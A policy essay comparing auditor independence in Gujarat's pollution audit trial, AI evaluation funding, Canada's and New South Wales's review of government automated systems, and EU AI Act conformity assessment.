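Gujarat's High Court introduced environmental audits in 1996 because government inspections seemed to be failing to enforce pollution limits. Each year, plants with a high potential to pollute had to hire a certified auditor. The auditor visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the air and wastewater, and sent a report to the plant and the regulator. The scheme already linked the type of reviewer to risk, since the most polluting plants had to use an engineering college or similar institution, while the next tier used private firms. The trial covered only the plants that used private firms.

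The rules gave these firms good reasons to be honest. They needed a new certificate every two years, they could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and they could lose their certificate for filing false reports. But a firm known for leniency could expect more work, because the plants hired the auditors.

Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit on average, and both auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000. Proper sampling and laboratory tests at a textile factory, the most common kind of plant in the study, cost about 40,000. At these prices, many auditors were evidently not taking all the readings they reported.

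### New rules for half the plants

The trial included 473 plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. The researchers randomly placed 233 of them under new rules, and the other 240 kept hiring their own auditors.

A plant under the new rules had to accept an auditor whom the researchers had drawn at random, so it could not look for one who would give it a better report. The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the average cost of real measurements and leave a small profit. Staff from engineering colleges then visited unannounced to repeat a random 20% of the readings at the same points in the plant, typically about ten days later. Auditors knew about these checks, but in the first year the researchers set no penalty for inaccuracy.

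In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. For each pollutant, the researchers calculated

(auditor's reading − repeat reading) ÷ standard deviation of the repeat readings,

where the standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary. They averaged the results for water and for air, and then averaged those two figures to get a score for each auditor, with 0 meaning perfect agreement. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

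### What auditors reported and what plants emitted

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of the plants that still hired their own auditors, without warning those auditors. The auditors had reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the legal limit for airborne particles, but the repeat readings showed that 59% did. The auditors had reported 73% of the plants at between 75% and 100% of the limit, but only 19% of the repeat readings fell in that range. Careless measurement would have produced errors in both directions, so this clustering just below the limit is strong evidence that auditors were making up numbers.

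Across all pollutants, auditors hired by plants falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new rules cut that share by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some false reporting continued, since auditors under the new rules placed 39% of particle readings in the band just below the limit, compared with 14% of the repeat readings.

Nine firms in the first year and 15 in the second worked under both sets of rules at once. The same firm's readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show a pollutant within the limit at plants under the new rules than at plants that had hired it. Each firm had the same staff and skills in both cases, so better auditors don't explain the difference. The firms were also third parties in both cases, so a reviewer's third-party status is weak evidence that its reports are honest.

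Plants under the new rules responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the comparison group's. J-PAL, a research centre with which the four economists are affiliated, reports a 28% reduction in its case study *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. The size of the effect is uncertain, because a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of it. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, the estimated reduction fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

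The share of readings within the legal limits barely rose, because the cuts came mainly from the dirtiest plants, and many of these remained over the limit. These plants probably cut the most because the regulator was most likely to act on honest reports about them. When its inspectors found pollution of up to 1.5 times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the plant's electricity in fewer than 10% of cases. At more than ten times the limit, it did so in over 70% of cases.

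### Which part of the package worked

The researchers introduced the changes together, so they cannot say how much changing the source of payment would achieve alone. They argue that the parts depend on each other. If the fee rose and nobody checked the work, auditors could keep the extra money or hand it back to the plant. If colleges checked the readings but plants still hired the auditors, auditors could still win business by being lenient. Random assignment would not help much if the fee were too low to pay for real tests.

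The costs support the view that a higher fee was not enough. The fee was about 21,000 rupees above the usual price, but Duflo and colleagues estimate that taking proper measurements cost an auditor an extra 26,000. On average, an auditor would have earned more by taking the higher fee and continuing to make up the readings.

The evidence on the other parts is weaker. When accuracy pay began, reported pollution at plants under the new rules rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants. This suggests that the bonus mattered, but the comparison is over time and not randomised. On payment, the researchers cite Strobl and Xia (2011), who compared the ratings that two credit rating agencies gave the same companies. The rated companies paid one agency, and investors paid the other. The gap between the ratings was larger where the agency paid by the rated companies plausibly had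 more business at stake.

Italian mayors used to choose the auditors who reviewed their town's budget, until a 2011 reform replaced this with a random draw. The reform reached each town when its current auditor's term expired, so *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs* (Vannutelli, 2022) could compare towns that switched early with those that switched later. Towns with randomly assigned auditors increased their debt repayments by 9% and their net budget surplus by 8%, mainly where the new auditor lived at least an hour away. This comes closer than the Gujarat trial to isolating the effect of who chooses the auditor, although the reform also set minimum experience requirements and ended nearly all reappointments.

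The Gujarat results have other limits. Roughly 30% of plants in each group filed no audit in a given year, and the new rules did not significantly change that. Two years may also be too short to show whether the colleges would eventually collude with the auditors they checked. Duflo and colleagues put the benefits at about $7,300 per plant and the costs at $1,300, but they call these numbers "far from definitive". They also did not vary the auditor's independence with the plant's risk, so the trial is good evidence for independent auditing in general but only indirect evidence for increasing independence as risk rises.

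### What governments adopted

Gujarat changed its rules in 2015. J-PAL reports that software now assigns auditors at random, so neither auditors nor the regulator's officials can influence who audits whom, and that plants pay a fixed fee. The guidelines also require someone to double-check the auditors' work, according to J-PAL's announcement, *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution*. The case study gives no later accuracy figures, so it is unclear whether the improvement lasted.

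India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) required random assignment nationwide in its Environment Audit Rules. But the rules leave the size of the fee and how it is paid to later guidelines, and two other clauses still refer to audits that the plant's operator assigns. When the government put the National Productivity Council in charge of the scheme in March 2026, auditors could not yet apply to join it. In Italy, the national government restored part of large municipalities' old power in December 2019 by letting them choose the head of their audit committee again. Audited bodies have reason to resist this kind of reform and may keep resisting for years after it becomes law.

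### Checking an AI auditor's work

Anyone adapting the Gujarat design to AI would need something to compare the auditor's findings with. Some AI reviews allow this. If an auditor reports how often a hiring tool selects men and women, a second team can run the same applications through the same version of the tool and compare the results. However, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, note that AI companies sometimes update a model during an evaluation, and that outsiders have limited means of detecting it. If a second team later got different results, the cause might be an update to the model rather than an error by the auditor.

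Checking an auditor's report is much harder when the auditor has searched for a danger and found none. A report that a model gives no useful help with building a weapon may reflect a thorough search or a lazy one, and a second team that also finds nothing does not show which it was. Paying auditors for accuracy makes little sense here, because the bonus would only reward them for agreeing with each other.

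A theoretical paper by Rahman (2012), which Duflo and colleagues cite, suggests a partial solution. In Rahman's scheme, whoever hires the monitor randomly changes what is being monitored and checks whether the monitor reports the change. A body that oversees AI auditors could similarly hide a known fault in a test model and record which auditors find it. That would test their diligence and skill, but only on faults someone thought to plant.

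### Other ways to pay and assign AI reviewers

Philanthropists and developers provide most of the money for assessing advanced AI models, according to Brundage and colleagues. An evaluator that refuses the developer's money still has a conflict of interest, because developers take part voluntarily and can withhold their next model. The evaluator may soften its findings to keep its access. A new source of money would therefore work much better if evaluators also had a guaranteed right of access. Brundage and colleagues discuss several possible payers and rules to limit financial ties, but recommend no particular payment model because there is so little evidence.

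A pooled fund is closest to the Gujarat design. Every developer would pay a levy, and a separate body would pay the auditors from it. Even a small levy could pay for a large expansion of AI auditing. But if an industry association runs the fund, the developers as a group still control the auditors' budget. There are also so few leading developers that an auditor who offends one may offend a large share of its funders. The auditors' fee would be harder to set than in Gujarat, where a flat rate worked because each audit took three days of sampling at fairly similar factories. AI reviews may range from running a standard test to months of work inside the company.

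Insurers lose money when they underestimate a risk, so they should want accurate reviews. Brundage and colleagues think this option deserves particular attention. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, are sceptical because of what happened with cyber insurance. Insurers had little data on past attacks, and they avoided close inspections for fear of losing customers to less demanding competitors. Many still rely on questionnaires, and most base premiums on a company's revenue or industry, so companies with better security get little or no discount.

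With AI, insurers would also have to guess which safeguards work, and the worst losses could exceed what they can cover. An insurer whose policy pays out at most $100 million has no financial reason to care whether an accident costs $200 million or $2 billion, but outside review matters most for the largest harms. Many insurers are also trying to avoid AI risk. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a news report that US state commissioners had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies. Business customers could pay for reviews instead, but they would mainly want to know about harm to themselves.

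A government-funded agency would not depend on the developer, but it may lack the staff or expertise to use the access the law gives it. Gujarat turned to private auditors because state inspections seemed to be failing. Resources also vary widely between countries. Brundage and colleagues report that the UK's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, while its US counterpart has much less. A government that wants its AI industry to grow quickly may also have a conflict of interest.

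A third body could choose the auditor, whoever pays. Random assignment requires a supply of roughly interchangeable auditors, and Gujarat had 42 firms in the first year of the trial. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on evaluating the most advanced AI for safety, and that they work in a handful of organisations, which often specialise. A random draw could therefore assign experts on biological weapons to test whether a model deceives its users.

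New auditors also need time to understand what they are reviewing. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where this takes a lot of work, as in financial auditing. In Italy, inexperience did less harm than one might expect, since in small towns the improvement came largely from auditors who were new to municipal work. But these auditors were experienced accountants, and a town's budget is much closer to ordinary accounting than an unreleased AI model is to anything an outsider has seen. Instead of drawing auditors at random, an official body could match each developer with a suitable specialist from a short approved list. Officials might then favour certain auditors, but the developer still could not choose a lenient one.

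## Risk-based review of government systems in Canada and New South Wales

Governments use automated systems to help decide who gets a benefit, who may enter the country and whom to investigate. The department that runs such a system has often built or commissioned it, and the people it affects cannot choose another provider. Canada's federal government and the Australian state of New South Wales (NSW) both require their departments to assess the risk of these systems and to get advice from outside the project when the risk is high enough. Both schemes are internal policy, not legislation, so they depend on one part of a government checking another.

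### From a questionnaire to an impact level

Canada's rules are in the *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, the staff of the committee of ministers that oversees federal administration. The directive took effect in 2019 and covers systems that departments developed or bought after April 2020. It applies to any tool, from a simple set of rules to a neural network, that makes or supports a decision about someone's legal rights, privileges or interests.

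A department must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment when it starts to design such a system, and again before launch. The May 2026 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points. Questions about data are worth up to 55 points, the impact on people and the environment 52, the project 22, the system 17, the algorithm 15 and the type of decision 8. Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 mitigation points, cover consultation and safeguards such as audit trails, privacy protection and appeals. A department that earns at least 80% of the mitigation points deducts 15% from its risk score. The final score, as a percentage of the maximum, determines which of four impact levels the system receives.

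| Impact level | Score | Minimum peer review | Who may decide a person's case | Who approves the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: little or none | 0–25% | None | The system alone | No special approval |
| 2: moderate | 26–50% | One expert, one report | The system alone | No special approval |
| 3: high | 51–75% | One expert, one report | A human makes the final decision | The department's top official |
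| 4: very high | 76–100% | Two experts, two independent reports | A human makes the final decision | The Treasury Board |

The last two columns follow the directive's 2023 text, which the government amended in June 2025. From Level 2 upwards, that text also requires departments to explain each refusal to the person concerned. Its staff training requirements increase with each level.

In a hypothetical example, a department assesses a system that helps decide who gets a disability benefit. It gives the system 13 points for the project, 9 for the system, 9 for the algorithm, 8 for the decision, 30 for impact and 26 for data. The total is 95 of 169 points, or 56%, which is Level 3. The department has earned 58 of the 77 mitigation points, or 75%, which is too few for a deduction. The department therefore needs a report from at least one outside expert and approval from its top official, and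 an employee must make the final decision on each claim.

Suppose the department earns four more mitigation points, perhaps by consulting more widely or keeping better records. Its mitigation score rises to 62, just over the 80% line, and its risk score falls from 95 to about 81, or 48%, which puts the system at Level 2. The peer review stays the same, but the top official no longer has to approve the system, and the system may refuse claims with no human involved.

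For other systems, the deduction reduces the number of reviewers required. A system with a risk score between 26% and about 29% drops to Level 1 and needs no reviewer. A system with a score between 76% and about 88% drops from Level 4 to Level 3 and needs one reviewer instead of two. Canada therefore bases its trigger for review partly on residual risk. Some credit for safeguards is reasonable, but at Level 1 no outside expert has to check that the safeguards exist.

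Adding up the points creates another weakness, because low scores in some areas can offset severe harm in another. A system with the maximum score for impact and decision type, but no points elsewhere, would score 60 of 169, or 36%, which is Level 2. This is an extreme case, since a system that can seriously harm people will usually also score points for its data. Under IEC 61508, the industrial safety standard, the worst consequence alone determines how independent the assessor of a hazard analysis must be, whereas in Canada no single kind of harm, however severe, is enough to require a second reviewer.

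The Secretariat also tells departments to select the lowest-scoring option when they do not know an answer. This is cautious for questions about safeguards, because the department gets no credit, but for questions about risk it can make the system appear less risky than it is. If the department in the example did not know the answers behind 11 of its 95 risk points, it would score 84 points, just under 50%, and the system would start at Level 2. The second assessment should correct this, but by then the department has designed the system around the lower level's requirements.

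### Choosing a peer reviewer

Departments find their own reviewers. Under the 2023 text, they may choose experts from any level of government, university faculty, researchers from non-governmental organisations, contracted vendors, or an advisory board specified by the Secretariat. At Level 4, a government expert must come from the National Research Council, Statistics Canada or the Communications Security Establishment, the country's electronic intelligence agency, rather than an ordinary department. Contracted vendors remain eligible at every level that requires review.

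The directive also allowed a department to publish the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal instead of using these experts. A journal's editor picks the referees, so they may be more independent than a consultant the department hired. But they would review the paper and might never see the system's code or data.

The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, first released in January 2025, adds rules on competence and conflicts of interest. A reviewer needs at least five years of relevant experience, or a mix of education and experience that the department accepts, and must be able to get the necessary security clearance. Reviewers must disclose any involvement in designing the system, any institutional or personal relationship that could bias them, and any payment for the review. If the department and reviewer cannot resolve a conflict, they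 should not sign an agreement, and the department should end any existing agreement.

The government advises departments to choose experts from outside their own organisation. If they use public servants, those reviewers should not work in a closely related area or have taken part in the project. Two departments should avoid reviewing each other's systems, because each would have a reason to be lenient. Any payment should be fair and documented, and go to the reviewer's institution where possible.

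At Levels 2 and 3, a qualified colleague from another branch may be enough, because looking outside the department is only recommended. The department also vets the reviewer for conflicts and pays any fee. A similar arrangement produced false readings in Gujarat, where factories hired their own pollution auditors. An official who has promised ministers a new system wants a favourable report, and a consultant may want the next contract, although a department has no profits to protect and a named professor whose report will be public has a reputation to lose.

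### What the reviewer does before launch

The Government of Canada says a review should take one to three months and should happen once there is a system to examine, but early enough to fix it. The department supplies documents on the model, its data, tests for bias, source code and plans for handling risk. Reviewers should have access to the model "where possible", and they do not have to reproduce the department's results. Reviewers who run no tests of their own may find that the department never compared error rates for men and women, but they are less likely to notice that it miscalculated those rates.

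The reviewer's first task is to check the answers in the impact assessment and confirm the level. If any answers are wrong, the reviewer should stop until the department resolves the discrepancies. In the example, the reviewer could ask for proof of the four extra mitigation points and, if the department had none, return the system to Level 3. This is a useful check on self-scoring, but it begins at Level 2, so a department that wrongly scores its system at Level 1 has no peer reviewer to correct it.

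The final report separates major problems, which often require substantial changes before launch, from minor ones. The department writes a response, and both documents go to the assistant deputy minister, the senior executive in charge of the programme. The department must then publish the report before the system goes live. It can publish a plain-language summary instead if it can justify withholding the rest on grounds such as security or privacy.

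At Levels 2 and 3, several reviewers may combine their findings into one report. At Level 4, at least two reports must be independent, which lets the public see whether the experts disagree and makes it less likely that one reviewer adopts the other's mistakes. But the government also wants reviewers to cover both technical and ethical questions. If a statistician writes one report and an ethicist the other, the review covers more questions, but only the statistician is likely to find a statistical error.

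### Slow compliance in Canada

Departments were slow to publish even the impact assessment questionnaires. In *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision-Making 3rd Review*, a 2022 consultation paper, Bitar, Hall and Deshaies counted five published since April 2019. As possible reasons for the low number, they cited the pandemic, departments that may not have known about the directive, and the fact that it covered only newer systems. Another federal agency had counted more than 300 AI projects across the government in 2019–20, but these were at varying stages and many probably fell outside the directive. More worryingly, departments had published some of the five assessments only after the system was in use. The Secretariat had not disciplined anyone under the directive.

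There was even less public record of peer reviews, because departments did not then have to publish them or complete them before launch. Bitar and colleagues argued that this wasted much of the reviews' value. Departments write their own impact assessments, so the public could use an outside expert's opinion to judge whether to believe them, and a review completed before launch could still influence the decision to go ahead. In April 2023, the government began requiring departments to publish peer reviews and complete them before launch.

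Compliance was still a concern a year later. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed that the responsible executive approve each impact assessment and send the Secretariat a signed summary of how the system met the rules. The Secretariat would publish an annual overview. Departments must now approve their assessments as well as update them, and the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* lists stronger accountability for senior officials among the June 2025 changes.

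By November 2025 the government had also published a first register of its AI systems, compiled partly from impact assessments and partly from access-to-information requests and answers to questions in parliament. The published assessments therefore did not cover every federal AI system, though this does not prove that departments were breaking the rules, because the register covers more than the directive does. A rule that sets the number of reviewers by risk level has no effect if the department never completes the questionnaire.

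### New South Wales in 2022: the agency rates what is left

The NSW Government's *Artificial intelligence assurance framework*, introduced in March 2022, made agencies rate their own risks on a five-step scale from very low to very high. It grouped its questions under five principles, such as fairness and accountability. If any residual risk was midrange or higher, the agency had to send its assessment to an AI review body. Agencies also had to do this for any project that cost more than A$5 million or drew on the state's Digital Restart Fund, whatever its risk.

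New South Wales gave a public-facing chatbot and a red-light camera as examples of midrange risk, and a system that reviewed people's eligibility for benefits without human input as an example of very high risk. If an agency could not answer a question, it had to treat the unknown as a midrange risk and start with a pilot, whereas a Canadian department may give an unknown risk the lowest score. The state exempted widely available commercial products if the agency used them as intended and did not customise them.

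Four officers had to complete the assessment or confirm its result. One was responsible for how staff used the system's output, one for the project's outcomes, one for technical performance and one for data governance, and no one could hold more than one of these roles. This separation prevented an officer who wanted the project to succeed from being the only judge of whether the data were good enough, and it can reveal disagreements before an outside review. It is still a weak form of independence, because all four may work for the same agency and under the same pressure to deliver.

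The state also told agencies to pilot every system before using it widely. Where midrange or higher harm remained possible, the pilot was compulsory and agencies had to formally review the benefits afterwards. A pilot can reveal problems that no reviewer would find in the documents, such as staff ignoring an alarm because it goes off too often. The state warned, however, that a test can do real harm if the system is already making decisions that matter to people, even if those people volunteered.

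Agencies then had to keep monitoring for harm. For systems that continued to learn during operation, the state recommended checking and recalibrating performance every month at low risk and every week at moderate risk. High- and very-high-risk systems needed a custom schedule, which makes sense for systems that differ widely but left the highest-risk ones without a stated minimum. Agencies running high-risk systems in real time also had to plan regular external audits of how well their safeguards worked. Canada's peer review includes no such audit, since it takes place before launch and the department does the monitoring afterwards.

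### Two changes to the trigger

In April 2024, officials told the state parliament that agencies still had to refer midrange risks (NSW Department of Customer Service, *Answers to Questions on Notice*, 2024). The NSW Government then replaced the framework with *The NSW AI Assessment Framework*, which began with seven screening questions, including whether the system influenced government decisions with legal effects, acted without a person starting it, or used sensitive data. A single "yes" meant the system was potentially at "elevated risk", and an agency that was unsure had to assume it was.

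An elevated-risk system needed extra safeguards, but not necessarily an outside review. According to OpenGov Asia, the agency put the safeguards in place, rated the remaining risk itself, and referred the system only if that risk was still high. InnovationAus reported that the change would take effect in October. A large budget alone may also have stopped being enough for referral. The NSW Government's *New AI framework upholds safe use of transformative technology* described committee review for projects that cost more than A$5 million and were also higher risk. Cost is a crude measure of danger, but it is harder for an agency to understate than a risk rating.

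The state launched another redesign after October 2025. Agencies now answer 16 questions on topics such as the system's autonomy, its data and the decisions it influences, and a spreadsheet calculates the risk before counting any safeguards. According to CSIRO, the national research agency that helped develop the questions, the designers deliberately avoided asking whether an agency had used a particular safeguard. They also defined 32 critical uses in advance, including health diagnosis. Agencies must refer high- and critical-risk systems to the AI Review Committee, according to Digital NSW's *AI Review Committee* page.

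| Version | Who sets the rating | Which risk counts | What goes to the committee because of its risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | The agency | After safeguards | Midrange or higher |
| 2024 | The agency, after a screen for elevated risk | After safeguards | High or higher |
| Redesign | A fixed formula applied to the agency's answers | Before safeguards | High or critical |

Both of the later versions set the threshold at "high", but the word means different things in each. In 2022, a chatbot that helps people apply for government services would typically have been a midrange risk, and the committee would have reviewed it unless the agency's safeguards reduced the risk to low. Under the 2024 rules, the same midrange rating would have kept it away from the committee. The redesign more than reversed that change for systems like this one. The NSW Government's *NSW strengthens AI oversight with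 modernised framework* uses such a chatbot as its example of a high-risk system that must go to the committee, because it may collect sensitive information and influence the advice people receive.

The new assessment in New South Wales may not reach systems that agencies approved before it took effect. iTnews' *NSW gov to make AI risk assessments less "subjective"* reported that existing systems would not need a new assessment unless their scope, risk or features had changed greatly. A chatbot that avoided review in early 2025 could keep running without one, while an identical new chatbot would have to go to the committee. Agencies must repeat the assessment when a system's features, data, purpose or decision context changes, according to Apolitical's *New South Wales AI Assessment Framework*. Canada similarly requires a new impact assessment after a significant modification.

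### More reviewers, or a different one

As risk rises, Canada mainly adds reviewers. The minimum rises from one expert at Level 2 to two at Level 4, but most of the list of eligible reviewers stays the same and the department still chooses from it. NSW instead adds a different kind of reviewer. The agency's own officers alone assess systems below the threshold, while a standing committee also assesses those above it.

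An agency in New South Wales does not choose the committee that reviews its system, so it cannot pick a lenient reviewer. Because the committee is permanent, it may also recognise a flaw it has already seen in similar software bought by other agencies. Canadian departments with the same flawed software might each hire a different expert, and those experts might never speak to each other. However, Canada can draw on every suitable university and research group in the country, while a single committee can delay reviews and may lack a specialist in the system under review.

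The committee is also partly inside the government, because it combines independent experts with public servants. It began with 11 members, according to iTnews' *NSW govt names inaugural AI committee members*. In September 2025 the NSW Government appointed Edward Santow, a former national human rights commissioner, as its independent chair. The seven new members included a director of Amnesty International Australia, an insurance company's privacy chief and an assistant commissioner of the NSW Police, according to InnovationAus' *NSW government sets up centralised AI office*. A senior police officer knows how public agencies work, but a review of a police system would count as independent only if the officer stepped aside from it.

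The Canadian scheme already has a similar option, since a department may ask the Secretariat for an advisory board instead of finding its own experts. Making that compulsory at Level 4 would combine the two approaches, because the department would get a second reviewer and would no longer control who it was.

### What a fixed formula can and cannot fix

Developers who rate their own risk can understate it, and how easily they can do so depends on whether they use judgment or a fixed formula. Under the first two NSW frameworks, officials had to judge whether a harm was midrange or high, and two honest people could disagree. A fixed formula removes much of this discretion. An official can call a moderate danger low without clearly lying, but it is harder to deny that a system handles health records. Canada has used a formula from the start. NSW moved to one because its officials found the old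 method too subjective, as Digital NSW's *AI for public servants* describes.

As Apolitical argues, an agency can no longer complete the assessment and then decide that nothing more is needed, but it still supplies the answers. An official who can finish the form in 15 minutes can also redo it with slightly different answers to see whether the referral disappears. Questions that call for judgement, such as how far a tool influences a decision, leave room for this. A list of critical uses leaves less, because anyone who knows what a tool is for can point out a wrong answer about whether it diagnoses patients.

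Canadian departments must publish their final impact assessments, so a journalist, a union or a rejected applicant can compare the answers with what the system does. They can do this even at Level 1, where there is no peer reviewer. In NSW, agencies must enter high-risk systems in their own AI registers, but this rule does not cover a system that an agency has wrongly rated low. Canada therefore has the better remedy for a false low score, provided that departments publish on time.

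### Advice that an agency may refuse

Neither government lets its reviewers stop a system. In 2022, NSW agencies could reject the review body's recommendations if they recorded their reasons, and the committee's advice is still not binding. A Canadian department may likewise explain why it has not accepted a recommendation, and the government encourages but does not require it to publish the explanation.

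There is a good case for not giving the review committee a veto. Officials, unlike a committee that discusses a system for a few hours, answer to ministers and the public for their programmes. If the committee had a veto, officials could blame it for whatever they launched with its approval. Reviewers might also become too cautious, since people would hold them responsible for a system that failed but would rarely notice the benefits of one they had blocked. Some recommendations will also be wrong, because the reviewers know less about the programme than the people who run it.

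But the official who rejects the advice may be the one who most wants the system. Governments could judge whether advice is working by using the US bank supervisors' idea of effective challenge, which requires reviewers to have enough influence to get a model changed. A veto would add little if agencies already follow most serious recommendations, but the review is largely a formality if they routinely record a reason for rejecting them and carry on. To find out, a government would have to publish each recommendation and what the agency did about it.

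Canada's 2023 text gives reviewers some influence over the riskiest systems without making them responsible for the programme. The experts advise, but at Level 4 the Treasury Board decides whether the system may operate, and its ministers can read both reports first. In NSW the agency keeps full authority over the decision even for a critical-risk system, so the committee can only try to persuade it.

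### The case for a higher threshold

NSW could defend its 2024 decision to stop referring midrange risks by pointing to speed and scarce expertise. Digital NSW says the old assessment could take 40 hours or more and needed a lot of specialist input, which was a barrier for low-risk uses. A small committee that reviews more systems also has less time for each, and agencies wait longer.

An illustration shows how strong this argument can be. Suppose that the committee has 400 hours a year and that agencies propose 100 systems, each with a 5% chance of a serious fault. A fault would do A$1 million of harm in each of 80 midrange systems and A$20 million in each of 20 high-risk ones. If the committee reviews all 100, it has four hours for each and catches, say, 20% of the faults. If it reviews only the 20 high-risk systems, it has 20 hours for each and catches 60%. The expected harm it prevents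 is then:

- all 100 systems: 0.20 × 0.05 × (80 × A$1 million + 20 × A$20 million) = A$4.8 million
- high-risk systems only: 0.60 × 0.05 × 20 × A$20 million = A$12 million

The higher threshold prevents two and a half times as much harm as the lower one. Agencies would have to misclassify 12 of the 20 high-risk systems as midrange before the two thresholds prevented equal harm, assuming that the committee gained nothing from having more time to review the other eight.

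The result depends on the committee's hours being fixed. Reviewing the 80 midrange systems with the same care would take another 1,600 hours and prevent a further A$2.4 million of harm, or A$1,500 per hour. If the state could hire competent reviewers for less than that, the harm from raising the threshold would exceed the savings. Critics could then fairly call the 2024 change a dilution, especially since agencies were still rating the effect of their own safeguards.

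The later redesign also weakens the argument for raising the review threshold to save time. NSW cut the time for a first assessment to less than half an hour while returning at least some systems to the committee for review. Most of the delay for low-risk projects came from the long questionnaire, which the state could shorten without raising the threshold. But if every public chatbot that handles applications counts as high risk, the committee could soon face the same shortage of time that justified the 2024 threshold.

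They could relieve some of that pressure by giving routine systems a shorter review, and use a little of the time saved to check a random sample of the ratings below the threshold, as with the repeat readings in Gujarat. In the example, checking five of the 80 midrange systems for four hours each would take 20 hours, or 5% of the committee's time for the year. Agencies would then have a reason to answer carefully, and after a few years the state would have some idea of how often they had rated a dangerous system too low.

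## Self-assessment and outside assessment under the EU AI Act

Canada's directive and the New South Wales framework bind only government departments. The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, also binds private companies, including foreign ones that sell in the EU. It bans a few uses of AI, such as certain kinds of social scoring, and sets strict requirements for "high-risk" systems. Most systems fall into neither group. The European Commission, the EU's executive, cites an estimate from the drafting stage that 85% of AI systems would face no requirements.

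Before a high-risk system goes on sale or into use, it must pass a conformity assessment, a check that it meets the Act's requirements, including those on data quality, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy. The provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, is responsible for the assessment. Article 43 sets out when the provider may do it alone. In July 2026 legislators postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 and August 2028, so there is no record yet of how Article 43 works in practice. The rules for general-purpose models already apply.

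### Three ways to assess a high-risk system

An AI system is high-risk if its use appears in Annex III of the Act, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. It is also high-risk if it is a product, or the safety component of a product, for which EU product law requires outside assessment, as it does for lifts and many medical devices.

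In every Annex III area except biometrics, the provider assesses its own system under the internal control procedure in Annex VI. According to the guide *EU AI Act Conformity Assessment*, the provider first verifies its quality management system, which is its set of procedures for designing, testing and correcting its products. It compares the AI system's technical documentation with the Act's requirements, and checks that its development process and monitoring plan match that documentation. The provider then signs a declaration of conformity, attaches the CE mark found on regulated goods in Europe, and enters the system in an EU database.

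No outsider has to see the documentation before release. According to the Commission, the Act requires no particular internal governance, so the provider does not need a separate department for the work, and the people who built the system may assess it themselves. IEC 61508, by contrast, requires an independent person even at its lowest safety integrity level.

Biometric systems may need a notified body, an outside certifier that a member state has designated. Under Annex VII, the notified body assesses the quality management system and the technical documentation, then keeps checking that the provider follows its own procedures. The provider may choose internal control instead if it has fully applied harmonised standards, which are technical standards that European standards organisations write at the Commission's request. A system that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to meet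 the legal requirements that the standard covers. If no such standard exists, the Commission can write "common specifications" with the same effect. Without either, the provider must use a notified body.

AI in regulated products follows the assessment procedure in the product's own law. If that law requires a notified body to assess the product, the same body also checks compliance with the AI requirements during that procedure.

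### How independent a notified body is

Article 31 requires a notified body to be independent of the provider, the provider's competitors and anyone else with an economic interest in the system. Its managers and assessors may not take part in designing, developing, marketing or using such systems, and it may not offer consultancy that could compromise its judgement. It must also have enough competent staff of its own to judge any work it subcontracts.

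These rules provide technical and managerial independence, but much less financial independence. According to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, the provider may choose any notified body designated for its type of system. The provider also pays the fees. Gujarat's factories likewise chose and paid their pollution auditors. The Act has some safeguards that Gujarat initially lacked. A body that refuses a certificate must inform the others, which makes it harder for a provider to try again elsewhere, and a national authority can withdraw a careless body's designation.

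Safeguards like these have failed before. The German certifier TÜV Rheinland approved the quality system of Poly Implant Prothèse, a French maker of breast implants, from 1997 until 2010, when French inspectors discovered that the company had been filling implants with cheap industrial silicone and hiding it before the certifier's announced visits. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice held that notified bodies had no general duty under the law of the time to inspect without warning or to test the devices. The EU has since made unannounced audits compulsory for medical devices. An AI provider could similarly prepare documents that hide a system's faults from an assessor who never tests it.

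For a few systems, the Commission, rather than the provider, will assign the assessment to a notified body. The EU added this rule in July 2026 through amendments called the Digital Omnibus (official text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). It applies when a high-risk system needs outside assessment and is either part of a very large online platform or built on a general-purpose model from the same company. The notified body then acts on the Commission's behalf, and the Commission can remove it if it performs badly. The provider still pays the notified body directly, but the body has less reason to please the provider because the Commission decides who gets the next job. The rule excludes AI in regulated products and systems run by the police, so it mainly covers private biometric systems.

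### A hiring tool, a face identification system and a medical device

Suppose a company sells a tool that ranks job applications. Employment is an Annex III area, so the company assesses the tool itself. It has to examine its training data for bias, but nobody outside the company needs to confirm the results before employers start using the tool. The same rule applies whether the tool will rank 500 applicants a year or five million.

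The company may also decide that its tool is not high-risk. The Act exempts an Annex III system that does not materially influence decisions, such as one that only converts CVs into a standard format. The exemption does not cover tools that profile people. The company has to register a claimed exemption in the EU database, which gives outsiders, such as rejected applicants, a chance to challenge it. But the Omnibus removed the duty to include a short summary of the reasons, which makes it harder for them to judge whether the exemption is justified.

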